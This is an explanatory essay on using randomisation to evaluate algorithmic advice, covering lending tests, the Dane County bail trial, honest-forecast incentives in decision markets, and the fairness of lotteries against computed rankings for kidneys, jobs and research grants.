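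Repeating the decision further lowers the rate of extra mistakes that comes with this protection. With two advisers, Hedge leads the manager to make at most about 6 extra mistakes in 100 decisions, or 6%. Over 10,000 decisions the limit is about 59, or 0.6%, because she has more time to find out which adviser is better and needs to hedge less. The surgeon who faces a single decision with unfamiliar software has no chance to learn this way, so does not benefit from the lower rate.

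A good record therefore removes most of the reason to randomise, as long as the future resembles the past. The record is much less reassuring if someone could tamper with the software, because an attacker has good reason to leave the advice alone until a decision is important enough to corrupt.

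## Can random assignment show whether advice deserves trust?

A good record is a reason to trust advice, but most records don't show what would have happened if people had decided differently. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Its software recommends approving 600 and rejecting 400, and staff always follow it. After a year, the lender knows how many of its borrowers defaulted, but not how many of the rejected applicants would have, because it never lent to them. The software could be rejecting hundreds of reliable people a month, and the record wouldn't show it.

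Letting staff override the software doesn't show how rejected applicants in general would repay. Suppose a loan officer approves 20 of 400 rejected applicants because they strike her as dependable, and only one defaults. The lender has learned something about applicants who impress loan officers, but the other 380 may be quite different.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. He could look up whether borrowers had repaid the loans that officers approved, but applicants whom officers refused had no repayment record. He could therefore check whether the software would refuse bad borrowers whom officers had approved, but not whether it would approve good borrowers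 whom officers had refused.

### Lending to a few rejected applicants

The lender can fill the gap by approving each rejected applicant with a probability of 5%, whatever the staff think of them. That adds about 20 loans a month. Suppose that after ten months, 30 of the 200 borrowers have defaulted. Because the lender chose them at random, they should be typical of everyone the software rejects, so the estimated default rate for the whole group is 15%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 21%. If the lender had stopped after one month with 3 defaults out of 20, the range would have been 3% to 38%.

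Each of these loans represents 1/0.05 = 20 rejected applicants, so the 170 borrowers who repaid represent about 3,400 of the 4,000 people the software rejected in those ten months.

The software may still have been right to reject them. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $900, lending is worthwhile only when the chance of default is below 10%. At 15%, each random loan loses $50 on average, so the rejected applicants are a bad risk as a group. The test has cost the lender $10,000, but the lender now knows how much good business it is giving up. It can also look for types of applicant, such as people with short credit histories, whose risk the software overestimates.

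The lender could spend less by lending at random only to applicants who narrowly missed approval. It would then learn whether to move the cutoff a little, but it would learn nothing about applicants far below it.

### Randomising the advice instead of the decision

A court can't easily release defendants at random to see what they do. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by using defendants who had already been randomly assigned to judges with different habits. Another solution is to leave every decision to a judge and randomise which judges see the advice.

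Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of computed advice to judges from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The county was introducing the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, along with a recommendation based on the scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd.

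Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they didn't, so seeing it raised the rate of agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without random assignment, someone could easily have attributed the whole 75.5% to the algorithm's influence.

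To find out whether the advice made decisions better, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then commits a crime, which shows up in police records. The other is demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe directly. But the random split means that both groups of arrestees should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges correctly release more of these people in one group, they must be demanding bail from fewer of them. So

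change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works.

| | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |

Unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points and wrong releases by 1.1, a combined drop of about 1.7 points. With this many cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 7 points in either direction. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

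The researchers could also draw some conclusions about how the algorithm would have done alone, although it never decided a case. In the cases without advice, judges released 195 people from whom the algorithm would have demanded bail, and demanded bail from 89 whom it would have released. Because the 195 were released, their behaviour is on record. Suppose 160 of them stayed out of trouble. The algorithm would have demanded bail unnecessarily from all 160 and spared at most 89 others from unnecessary bail, so it would have made at least 71 more such mistakes than the judges did. The researchers used this reasoning to conclude that the algorithm alone would have demanded bail unnecessarily much more often than the judges, as would Llama 3, a language model that is now very dated.

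This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that an algorithm would have done better than 90% of judges, but they compared each judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended bail in 36% of cases, while judges demanded it in 25%, and the comparison there counts the algorithm's severity against it. That severity depends on a cutoff, which reflects how the county weighs unnecessary demands for bail against wrong releases, and the county could have changed it without changing the scores. For violent crime, the data favour the judges if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63, so someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad can't tell from the data which did better.

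*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found that the advice influenced some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for risk of new crime, judges released 45% on a promise when they saw the scores and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the group with advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

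Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave badly after one bail decision and well after another. If that is right, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime, so outcomes alone are a poor test of whether the advice was good.

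### Two scores for the same applicant

A trial can also randomly assign which advice people see. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. The models were trained on slightly different data and were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

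When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could well be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. I would be a little more cautious, because only about 4% of these applicants got in. An effect of 0.42 points is therefore about a tenth of their chances, and the data are compatible with an effect of about one point, or a quarter of their chances. But there was no sign of an effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, who were more likely to be admitted and among whom an effect should have been easier to see.

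Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or relied on them while ignoring small differences. Their experiment tests only whether an arbitrary choice between two reasonable models determines who gets in. It doesn't show whether the officers were right to treat the scores in either way, since there is no agreed measure of a correct admission.

### When people see the advice repeatedly

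Both trials randomised case by case, so the same people decided with and without the advice (or with each of two models' scores). This is a problem if using advice changes how people decide later cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had addressed this problem.

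They distinguish four effects. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of patients correctly before she has ever used a diagnostic program, and 80% when she first uses one. After a year of constant use, she has stopped checking its answers and gets 76% right. If she then loses access to it, she gets 64% right because she is out of practice.

| Effect | Comparison | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never using it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
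| Habituation | Long use against first use | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against never using it | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | Losing it after long use against never using it | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation, and a hospital needs to know it before buying the program. A trial that showed her the program's answers for a random half of her patients could give a badly wrong estimate of it. If using the program half the time eventually had the same effects on her habits, the trial would end up comparing 76% with 64%. The measured gain would be 12 points, twice the true figure, partly because the program had made her worse at working without it.

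Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always get the advice, some never would, and the rest would start or stop getting it at different times. This design can measure all four effects, but it needs many decision-makers and gives less precise estimates. Imai and colleagues looked for carry-over between cases in Dane County and found none, though they said their test might have been too weak to detect it.

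Effects can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Even a perfectly randomised trial there would have missed the fading if it had run for only six weeks.

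### Paying for honest forecasts

The gap in the record can also corrupt the advice itself. Suppose a shop manager asks a consultant to forecast how likely each of two promotions is to succeed, and runs the one with the higher forecast. The consultant believes that promotion A has a 50% chance and promotion B has a 10% chance. Her pay depends on the accuracy of her forecast for the promotion that the manager runs:

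score = 1 − (result − forecast)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If she couldn't influence the choice, she would maximise her expected score by stating her true belief. But she can influence it. If she is honest, the manager runs A, whose result is a toss-up, and she expects a score of 0.75. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance, the manager runs B, which will almost certainly fail as she predicted, and she expects 0.91. Nobody will ever find out that she lied about A.

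Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, studied this problem for decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option and someone then chooses on the basis of the forecasts. Their solution has two parts. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had. If *P* is the chance of each promotion and *S* the consultant's expected score for forecasting it, her expected pay is

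*P*(A) × *S*(A)/*P*(A) + *P*(B) × *S*(B)/*P*(B) = *S*(A) + *S*(B)

Suppose a manager runs the promotion with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. He scores the adviser's forecast for the promotion he runs, and divides that score by the chance he had of running it. The chances then cancel out in her expected score, so she no longer gains by steering him towards a predictable promotion. She can only improve her expected score by making both forecasts as accurate as possible.

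| The manager's method | Expected score if honest | Expected score if she says A has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the higher forecast | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Run it 90% of the time, score as usual | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Run it 90% of the time, divide the score by the chance | 1.66 | 1.46 |

Randomising isn't enough without the division, as the second row shows. The lender made the same correction when it counted each random loan as 20 applicants.

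According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance. The manager will want to keep the chance of running the worse promotion as small as possible. Suppose she pays $100 per point.

| Chance of running the lower forecast | Average chance of success | Consultant's pay if B runs and fails |
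|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | $198 |
| 10% | 46% | $990 |
| 1% | 49.6% | $9,900 |
| 0.1% | 49.96% | $99,000 |

The forecast for B still earns the consultant $91 on average in every row, but in the last row this average comes from a huge payment once in a thousand decisions. A consultant who dislikes risk, or doubts that a shop would pay her $99,000, has little reason to care about that payment. If the manager capped the pay at $1,000, lying would again earn more than honesty, about $92 on average compared with $76.

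Software doesn't want money, but developers who train a program to maximise its score on the chosen options could produce the same distorted forecasts.

In a later paper, Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder showed that a decision-maker can avoid random choice by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. If the manager pays the consultant $100 when the recommended promotion succeeds, the consultant expects $50 from recommending A and $10 from recommending B. The manager can then follow the recommendation every time, though she learns little about the promotion she didn't run. The scheme fails if B's supplier secretly pays the consultant more than $40 to recommend B.

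*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes another method, which is to score forecasts of something that can be observed whichever option is chosen, such as customers' survey ratings of each promotion. This method works only as well as the survey ratings predict sales. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists others, including payments that compensate an expert for her own stake in the decision.

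### Is it fair to the person who gets the worse option?

The random loans and the scheme for honest forecasts both require that someone sometimes receive the option that looks worse. A patient or a defendant can reasonably object that she is entitled to the best available judgement about her case, and that choosing at random uses her to collect information for others.

People usually defend random assignment by saying that nobody knows which option is better, that the chance of getting the worse one is small, or that little is at stake. The first is a good defence of the Dane County trial. Half of the arrestees got a hearing without the scores, as everyone had before, and nobody had shown that hearings with the scores were better.

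Lee and colleagues also relied on uncertainty. They thought it would be wrong to show officers a deliberately unfavourable score, but acceptable to choose at random between two equally defensible ones. But one of the two models was slightly more accurate on past data and gave applicants who were the first in their family to attend university scores about half a point higher. The researchers answered that this model's older training data might make it less reliable in the new year. They also conceded that the experiment had real consequences for applicants whose less favourable score was shown.

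Uncertainty about which option is better can't justify choosing at random to keep forecasts honest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* points out that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rank lower, and the better the forecasts are, the more certain it is that this option is worse. A shop can accept that when choosing a promotion, but a surgeon couldn't justify giving one patient in a hundred the inferior operation to keep her advisers honest.

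Using a small probability reduces harm less than it seems to. A 1% chance of a worse treatment is a small risk for each patient, but about 100 of 10,000 patients will get it. Lowering the chance also doesn't reduce the number of people a test needs. The lender needed 200 randomly approved loans to estimate the default rate to within about five points. If it had approved 0.5% of rejected applicants instead of 5%, it would have taken 100 months instead of ten to make the same 200 loans.

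Whether the stakes are low depends on who bears the risk. The lender only has to experiment on applicants it would otherwise reject, and it gives them the loan they asked for. It doesn't have to refuse applicants it would normally approve, because it already sees whether they repay. Some of the extra borrowers will still default and damage their credit, so the lender should keep these loans small. Releasing a random selection of high-risk defendants would also give them what they want, but it would put possible victims at risk without their consent.

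The ethical objection applies to untested advice as well. In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers were still waiting for two years of follow-up data and did not publish their final report until 2024. The scores turned out to do no measurable harm, but if they had been harmful, giving them to everyone would have exposed about twice as many people and left no comparison group for detecting the harm. When an institution intends to adopt advice anyway, providing it in a random half of cases first is easier to defend than providing it in every case at once.

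## Is a lottery fairer than a computed ranking?

A lender that approves rejected applicants at random does so to learn how they repay, whereas a hospital might draw lots to be fair. If it has one donor kidney and two suitable patients, one patient will go without, and a draw may be the fairest way to decide which. The same argument could apply wherever software ranks people for something scarce, such as job interviews or places on a training course.

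### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose Ann and Ben need the kidney equally, have waited equally long and would live equally long with it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the total is 1 whoever gets the kidney, so a coin toss between them is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Expected utility theory therefore ranks choosing Ann, choosing Ben and tossing a coin as equally good.

The economist Peter Diamond thought this was wrong. As Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Diamond was replying in 1967 to John Harsanyi, who had derived utilitarianism from a few axioms, including one that social choices should follow expected utility theory. Diamond argued that tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney directly to either patient, because it is fair to both. If he was right, that axiom fails in cases like this one.

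The philosopher John Broome developed a theory of why the toss is fairer. Some reasons for giving a person something are duties owed to her in particular, and Broome calls these claims. Ann's need gives her a claim to the kidney. Her employer's wish to have her back at work may be a reason to save her, but it doesn't give her a claim.

Broome takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal satisfaction. With one kidney and two patients, the hospital can achieve that only by letting the kidney go to waste. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, but it would also be wrong, because saving a life matters more than avoiding the unfairness of saving only one. If the hospital uses the kidney, the outcome has to be unequal, but the hospital can still treat Ann and Ben equally in one respect by giving them the same chance. The toss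 is therefore less fair than wasting the kidney but fairer than giving it to Ann without a toss.

Piller uses an example to show why someone might call waste fair. Two children want different family outings, and each would rather stay at home than see the other win a draw. Their parents may think this foolish but can understand the children's complaint.

### Is a chance worth anything to the loser?

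Broome wrote that a lottery gives each claimant "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, rejected the idea that a chance of getting a good can substitute for the good itself. If Ben loses the toss, he dies, and having had a 50% chance of surviving doesn't benefit him.

Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* develops this objection with a story about several hungry people and one can of food. Either everyone receives a can opener before the can is allocated, or the winner receives the can and an opener together. Under the first procedure everyone wants an opener, because the can is useless without one. But nobody would prefer that procedure just because the losers keep their openers. Henning thinks a chance is similar, in that it matters as a step towards the kidney and counting it as a further benefit would be double counting.

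Piller replies that critics have misread Broome, whose argument doesn't need chances to be valuable. On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally. It doesn't give the loser part of a kidney or a substitute for one. Piller admits that Broome's wording invites the critics' reading.

The reply deals with the can openers but leaves open why equal treatment in the draw should matter to someone who is no better off for it. Henning concludes that nobody has shown that a rescuer must draw lots between two people in equal danger, and that the rescuer may simply pick one. This conclusion is easier to accept for a lone rescuer at sea than for a hospital, which makes many such decisions and whose patients can't see why the staff picked one person over another.

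### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone argues that a lottery "sanitizes" a decision by preventing bad reasons from affecting it, according to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so it is appropriate only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, show how easily bad reasons can influence who gets what. Participants in their experiment, mostly German students, had to give €8 to one stranger and €2 to another. They knew only how each stranger had answered five political questions. In 28 groups, one stranger's answers were closer to the allocator's own, and in 25 of these the allocator gave that person the €8. The allocators themselves rated this procedure as much less fair than a random draw.

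Allocators still gave the larger sum to the politically closer stranger in 30 of 32 groups, even when the whole group could see everyone's political answers. But when allocators could publicly let a random device decide at no cost, most of them did.

A computed ranking would also have stopped allocators from favouring people who shared their politics, as long as the formula ignored politics. Stone's argument is therefore stronger against unaided human choice than against software. But software that has learned from biased decisions can also introduce bad reasons.

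### Why a score is not a claim

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to computed rankings. A score usually predicts an outcome, such as how long a patient will survive with a new kidney, but her claim to the kidney may also depend on how badly she needs it or how long she has waited. The prediction can also perpetuate an old injustice. Someone who couldn't afford good treatment in the past may have a shorter life expectancy now, and a ranking by life expectancy will then deny her treatment again.

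The prediction is also uncertain. In a dataset that researchers often use to test income predictions, 95% of people have the same recorded characteristics as at least one person in the high-income group and one in the low-income group. No model can separate such people using those characteristics alone.

Jain and colleagues propose two kinds of lottery. In a full weighted lottery, everyone with a claim takes part, and each person's chance of winning a round is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw. In a partial lottery, the people with the highest scores get the good outright, those with very low scores get nothing, and only people near the cutoff enter the draw.

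The proposal applies only to scarce goods that people compete for. A criminal court shouldn't draw lots, because each defendant is entitled to a judgement on her own case, whatever happens to the others.

### A score of 0.71 against a score of 0.69

Suppose a training course has one place left. Software gives one candidate a 0.71 chance of finishing the course and another a 0.69 chance. Each score has a margin of error of 0.05, meaning that the candidate's true chance has a 95% probability of lying within 0.05 of it. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the first candidate has about a 71% probability of really being the better one. (That this matches her score is a coincidence.)

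| How the course fills the place | First candidate's chance | Second candidate's chance | Expected finishers in 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 0% | 71 |
| Equal lottery among those above 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 70 |
| Lottery weighted by score | 50.7% | 49.3% | 70 |
| Lottery weighted by the probability of being better | 71% | 29% | 70.4 |

Under strict ranking, a small and doubtful difference in score makes one person certain to be chosen and leaves the other with no chance. Replacing the ranking with an equal lottery results in one fewer finisher in 100 cases. The lottery weighted by score is almost the same as a coin toss, and it ignores the margin of error. The method in the last row accounts for that margin, and resembles an earlier proposal that Jain and colleagues discuss.

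The equal lottery needs a threshold, and a candidate who scores 0.64 could complain about a threshold of 0.65 just as the second candidate complained about strict ranking. Weighting the lottery by score removes the threshold, but it gives a chance to people with very weak claims.

For two candidates with scores *a* and *b*, where *a* is the higher, a lottery weighted by score lowers the expected success rate by

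*b*(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Jain and colleagues compare two pairs of kidney patients, one with survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other with 0.99 and 0.01. The formula gives the same loss for both pairs, 0.0098, or about one life in 100 draws. Yet a draw seems reasonable for the first pair and outrageous for the second.

Piller's reading of Broome can explain that reaction, while expected survival can't. A ranking denies the weaker patient a 49% chance in the first pair but only a 1% chance in the second. If the weaker patient wins the draw, the result is slightly unfair in the first pair and extremely unfair in the second. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only between people whose claims are similar. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal", while Stone would use one only to break an exact tie.

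### What does the lottery cost?

Jain and colleagues tested their methods on Swiss records from 2003 covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help from job programmes. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of them, intended for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing at random would have been right 44% of the time, since that was the share of the whole group who stayed unemployed that long. Choosing the people with the highest computed scores was right about 63% of the time.

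When the researchers gave half the places to the highest scorers and drew lots for the other half among people near the cutoff, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. With 10,000 places, 80 fewer would go to people who needed them. The programme would keep about 96% of the model's advantage over choosing at random.

They also tried a method for finding people whose scores are unstable. They retrained each model 11 times on random halves of the data. If all 11 versions ranked someone in the top quarter, that person got a place outright. If only some versions did, the person entered a lottery weighted by the number of those versions.

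| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Accuracy of strict ranking | Accuracy with a lottery for unstable scores | Accuracy with an equally large lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The lottery reduces accuracy only slightly when it covers few places, but much more when it covers most of them. In the worst case in the table, accuracy falls by 4 points, about a fifth of the model's advantage over chance.

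Jain and colleagues suggest that some of the lost accuracy may be illusory, because the scores are too uncertain to show who has the stronger claim. That is only partly right, because an uncertain score still carries information. Someone who always picks the candidate with 0.71 will do slightly better over many cases than someone who tosses a coin. The better defence of the lottery is that it loses only a little accuracy near the cutoff.

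### One model used everywhere

A rejected applicant can usually try somewhere else. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision therefore wrongs nobody, unless the person affected has a special right to a reasoned one. For example, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she mostly harms her own business.

The situation changes if every employer uses the same rule. Creel and Hellman imagine a model whose training data include a few graduates of one college, all of whom happened to be bad employees. The model learns to reject that college's graduates, and if most employers use it, they are shut out of most of the job market with no benefit to anyone. The model could still pass standard tests of fairness between races or sexes, because the people it wrongly rejects may not belong to any protected group.

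More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, according to a figure that Jain and colleagues cite. Using several vendors may not make hiring decisions less uniform, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up this uniformity, partly by building randomness into the algorithms.

Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same pool of applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview. If each employer draws names at random instead, the total number of interviews is the same, but only about 6% of the applicants (0.75¹⁰) get none.

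No employer would want to ignore the scores completely. Under the partial lottery from the Swiss test, each employer would interview the top 12.5% and half of the next 25%, chosen by lot. Almost everyone in that middle group would get an interview somewhere, but the bottom 62.5% would get none. A lottery near the cutoff therefore protects people whom the model narrowly underrates, but it doesn't help the college graduates if the model puts them at the bottom.

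In simulations with slightly different scores for each decision-maker, Jain and colleagues found that accepting a loss of about 2 points in expected success could cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. The employers also have to draw separately, because if their shared vendor made one draw and sent everyone the result, the same people would again be rejected everywhere.

### Drawing lots for research grants

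Research funders have tried something close to the partial lottery. Reviewers' marks produce a ranking, but proposals near the cutoff are often hard to tell apart. New Zealand's health research funder has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* lists other schemes in Germany and Austria and notes that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots only to break ties.

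The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows first check whether each application is good enough, and the Academy then draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed, each application that passed had roughly a one in three chance of winning.

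The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants has grown by about 70% since the lottery began. The growth doesn't seem to be part of a general trend. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...?*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. Numbers rose in every group they examined, especially among Asian and British Asian researchers.

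Winners became more diverse too, but mainly because applicants did. Before the lottery, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. Afterwards, the figures were 19% and 17%, so the two-point gap remained. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding* reports an analysis that fits this. It found that random allocation in earlier rounds would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The lottery seems to have encouraged applications from people who expected reviewers to overlook them, whether or not reviewers had been doing so.

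The effect on workload is less clear. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the lottery has reduced the burden on reviewers. But with 70% more applications, reviewers' total work falls only if they spend at least 41% less time on each one. More researchers also spend time on applications that fail. If the number of grants stays the same, a 70% rise in applicants cuts the average applicant's chance by 41%.

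It is too early to say whether the lottery funds better or worse research. The grants last up to two years, so the Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly to see what the winners produce. A lottery makes it easier to measure how winning a grant affects researchers' output, because the losers are a fair comparison group for the winners. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used New Zealand's draws this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. With so few researchers, the study could detect only a large effect of winning.

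### What can the loser be told?

A draw gives the loser no reason for the result. After a ranking, she at least knows that someone else scored higher. Creel and Hellman point out that explanations also have practical uses. If a lender tells a woman that it refused her a loan because of a past bankruptcy, but she has never been bankrupt, she can have the mistake corrected.

Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a well-designed lottery gives losers a reason, namely that they could easily have won as the people they are now. Spiekermann imagines two 50-year-olds competing for something scarce, and an official who decides between them by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. Neither remembers the numbers, so each seems to have an even chance. But the loser's number sent him to a particular city, where he made his friends and became who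 he is. He would have needed a different life to win this way, whereas he could have won a fresh coin toss without being any different.

Many rankings have the same weakness as the old university numbers. The candidate with a score of 0.69 may have lost because of an old accident in the training data, and that accident will count against her every time someone uses the model. If she lost a fresh draw instead, her bad luck would affect only that decision.

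A funder that combines a threshold with a lottery can tell applicants who fail the threshold what was wrong with their proposals, and tell the rest that theirs were good enough to fund. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports the British Academy's head as saying that rejected applicants have accepted the result more readily since the lottery began. Patients may not react the same way, because they have much more to lose than a £10,000 grant, and the public's dislike of a lottery for vaccines suggests that they wouldn't.

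### Lotteries as an excuse for poor assessment

An institution might use a lottery to avoid the work of careful judgement. Piller imagines a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. He treats all of his students equally, so by Broome's definition he isn't unfair to any of them. But each student had a claim to have her essay read, and equal chances don't make up for ignoring what people are owed.

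The course with one place left would gain little from assessing its two candidates further if the margin of error were 0.05. Even a perfect assessment would raise the expected number of finishers only from 71 to about 71.7 in 100 cases, so a second interview would hardly be worthwhile and a draw would lose little. If the margin were 0.20, a perfect assessment would raise the number to about 75.8. The scores would be much less certain, but this would give the course more reason to find out which candidate is better, and a draw would be an excuse for not doing so.

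The British Academy's threshold raises a similar doubt. Reviewers may well be unable to separate two proposals near the middle of the 60% that pass, but they are more likely to be able to tell the best from the weakest. A funder could check by having two panels independently mark the same sample of proposals. If both panels put the same proposals at the top, the funder should support those outright and draw lots among the ones the panels disagree on.
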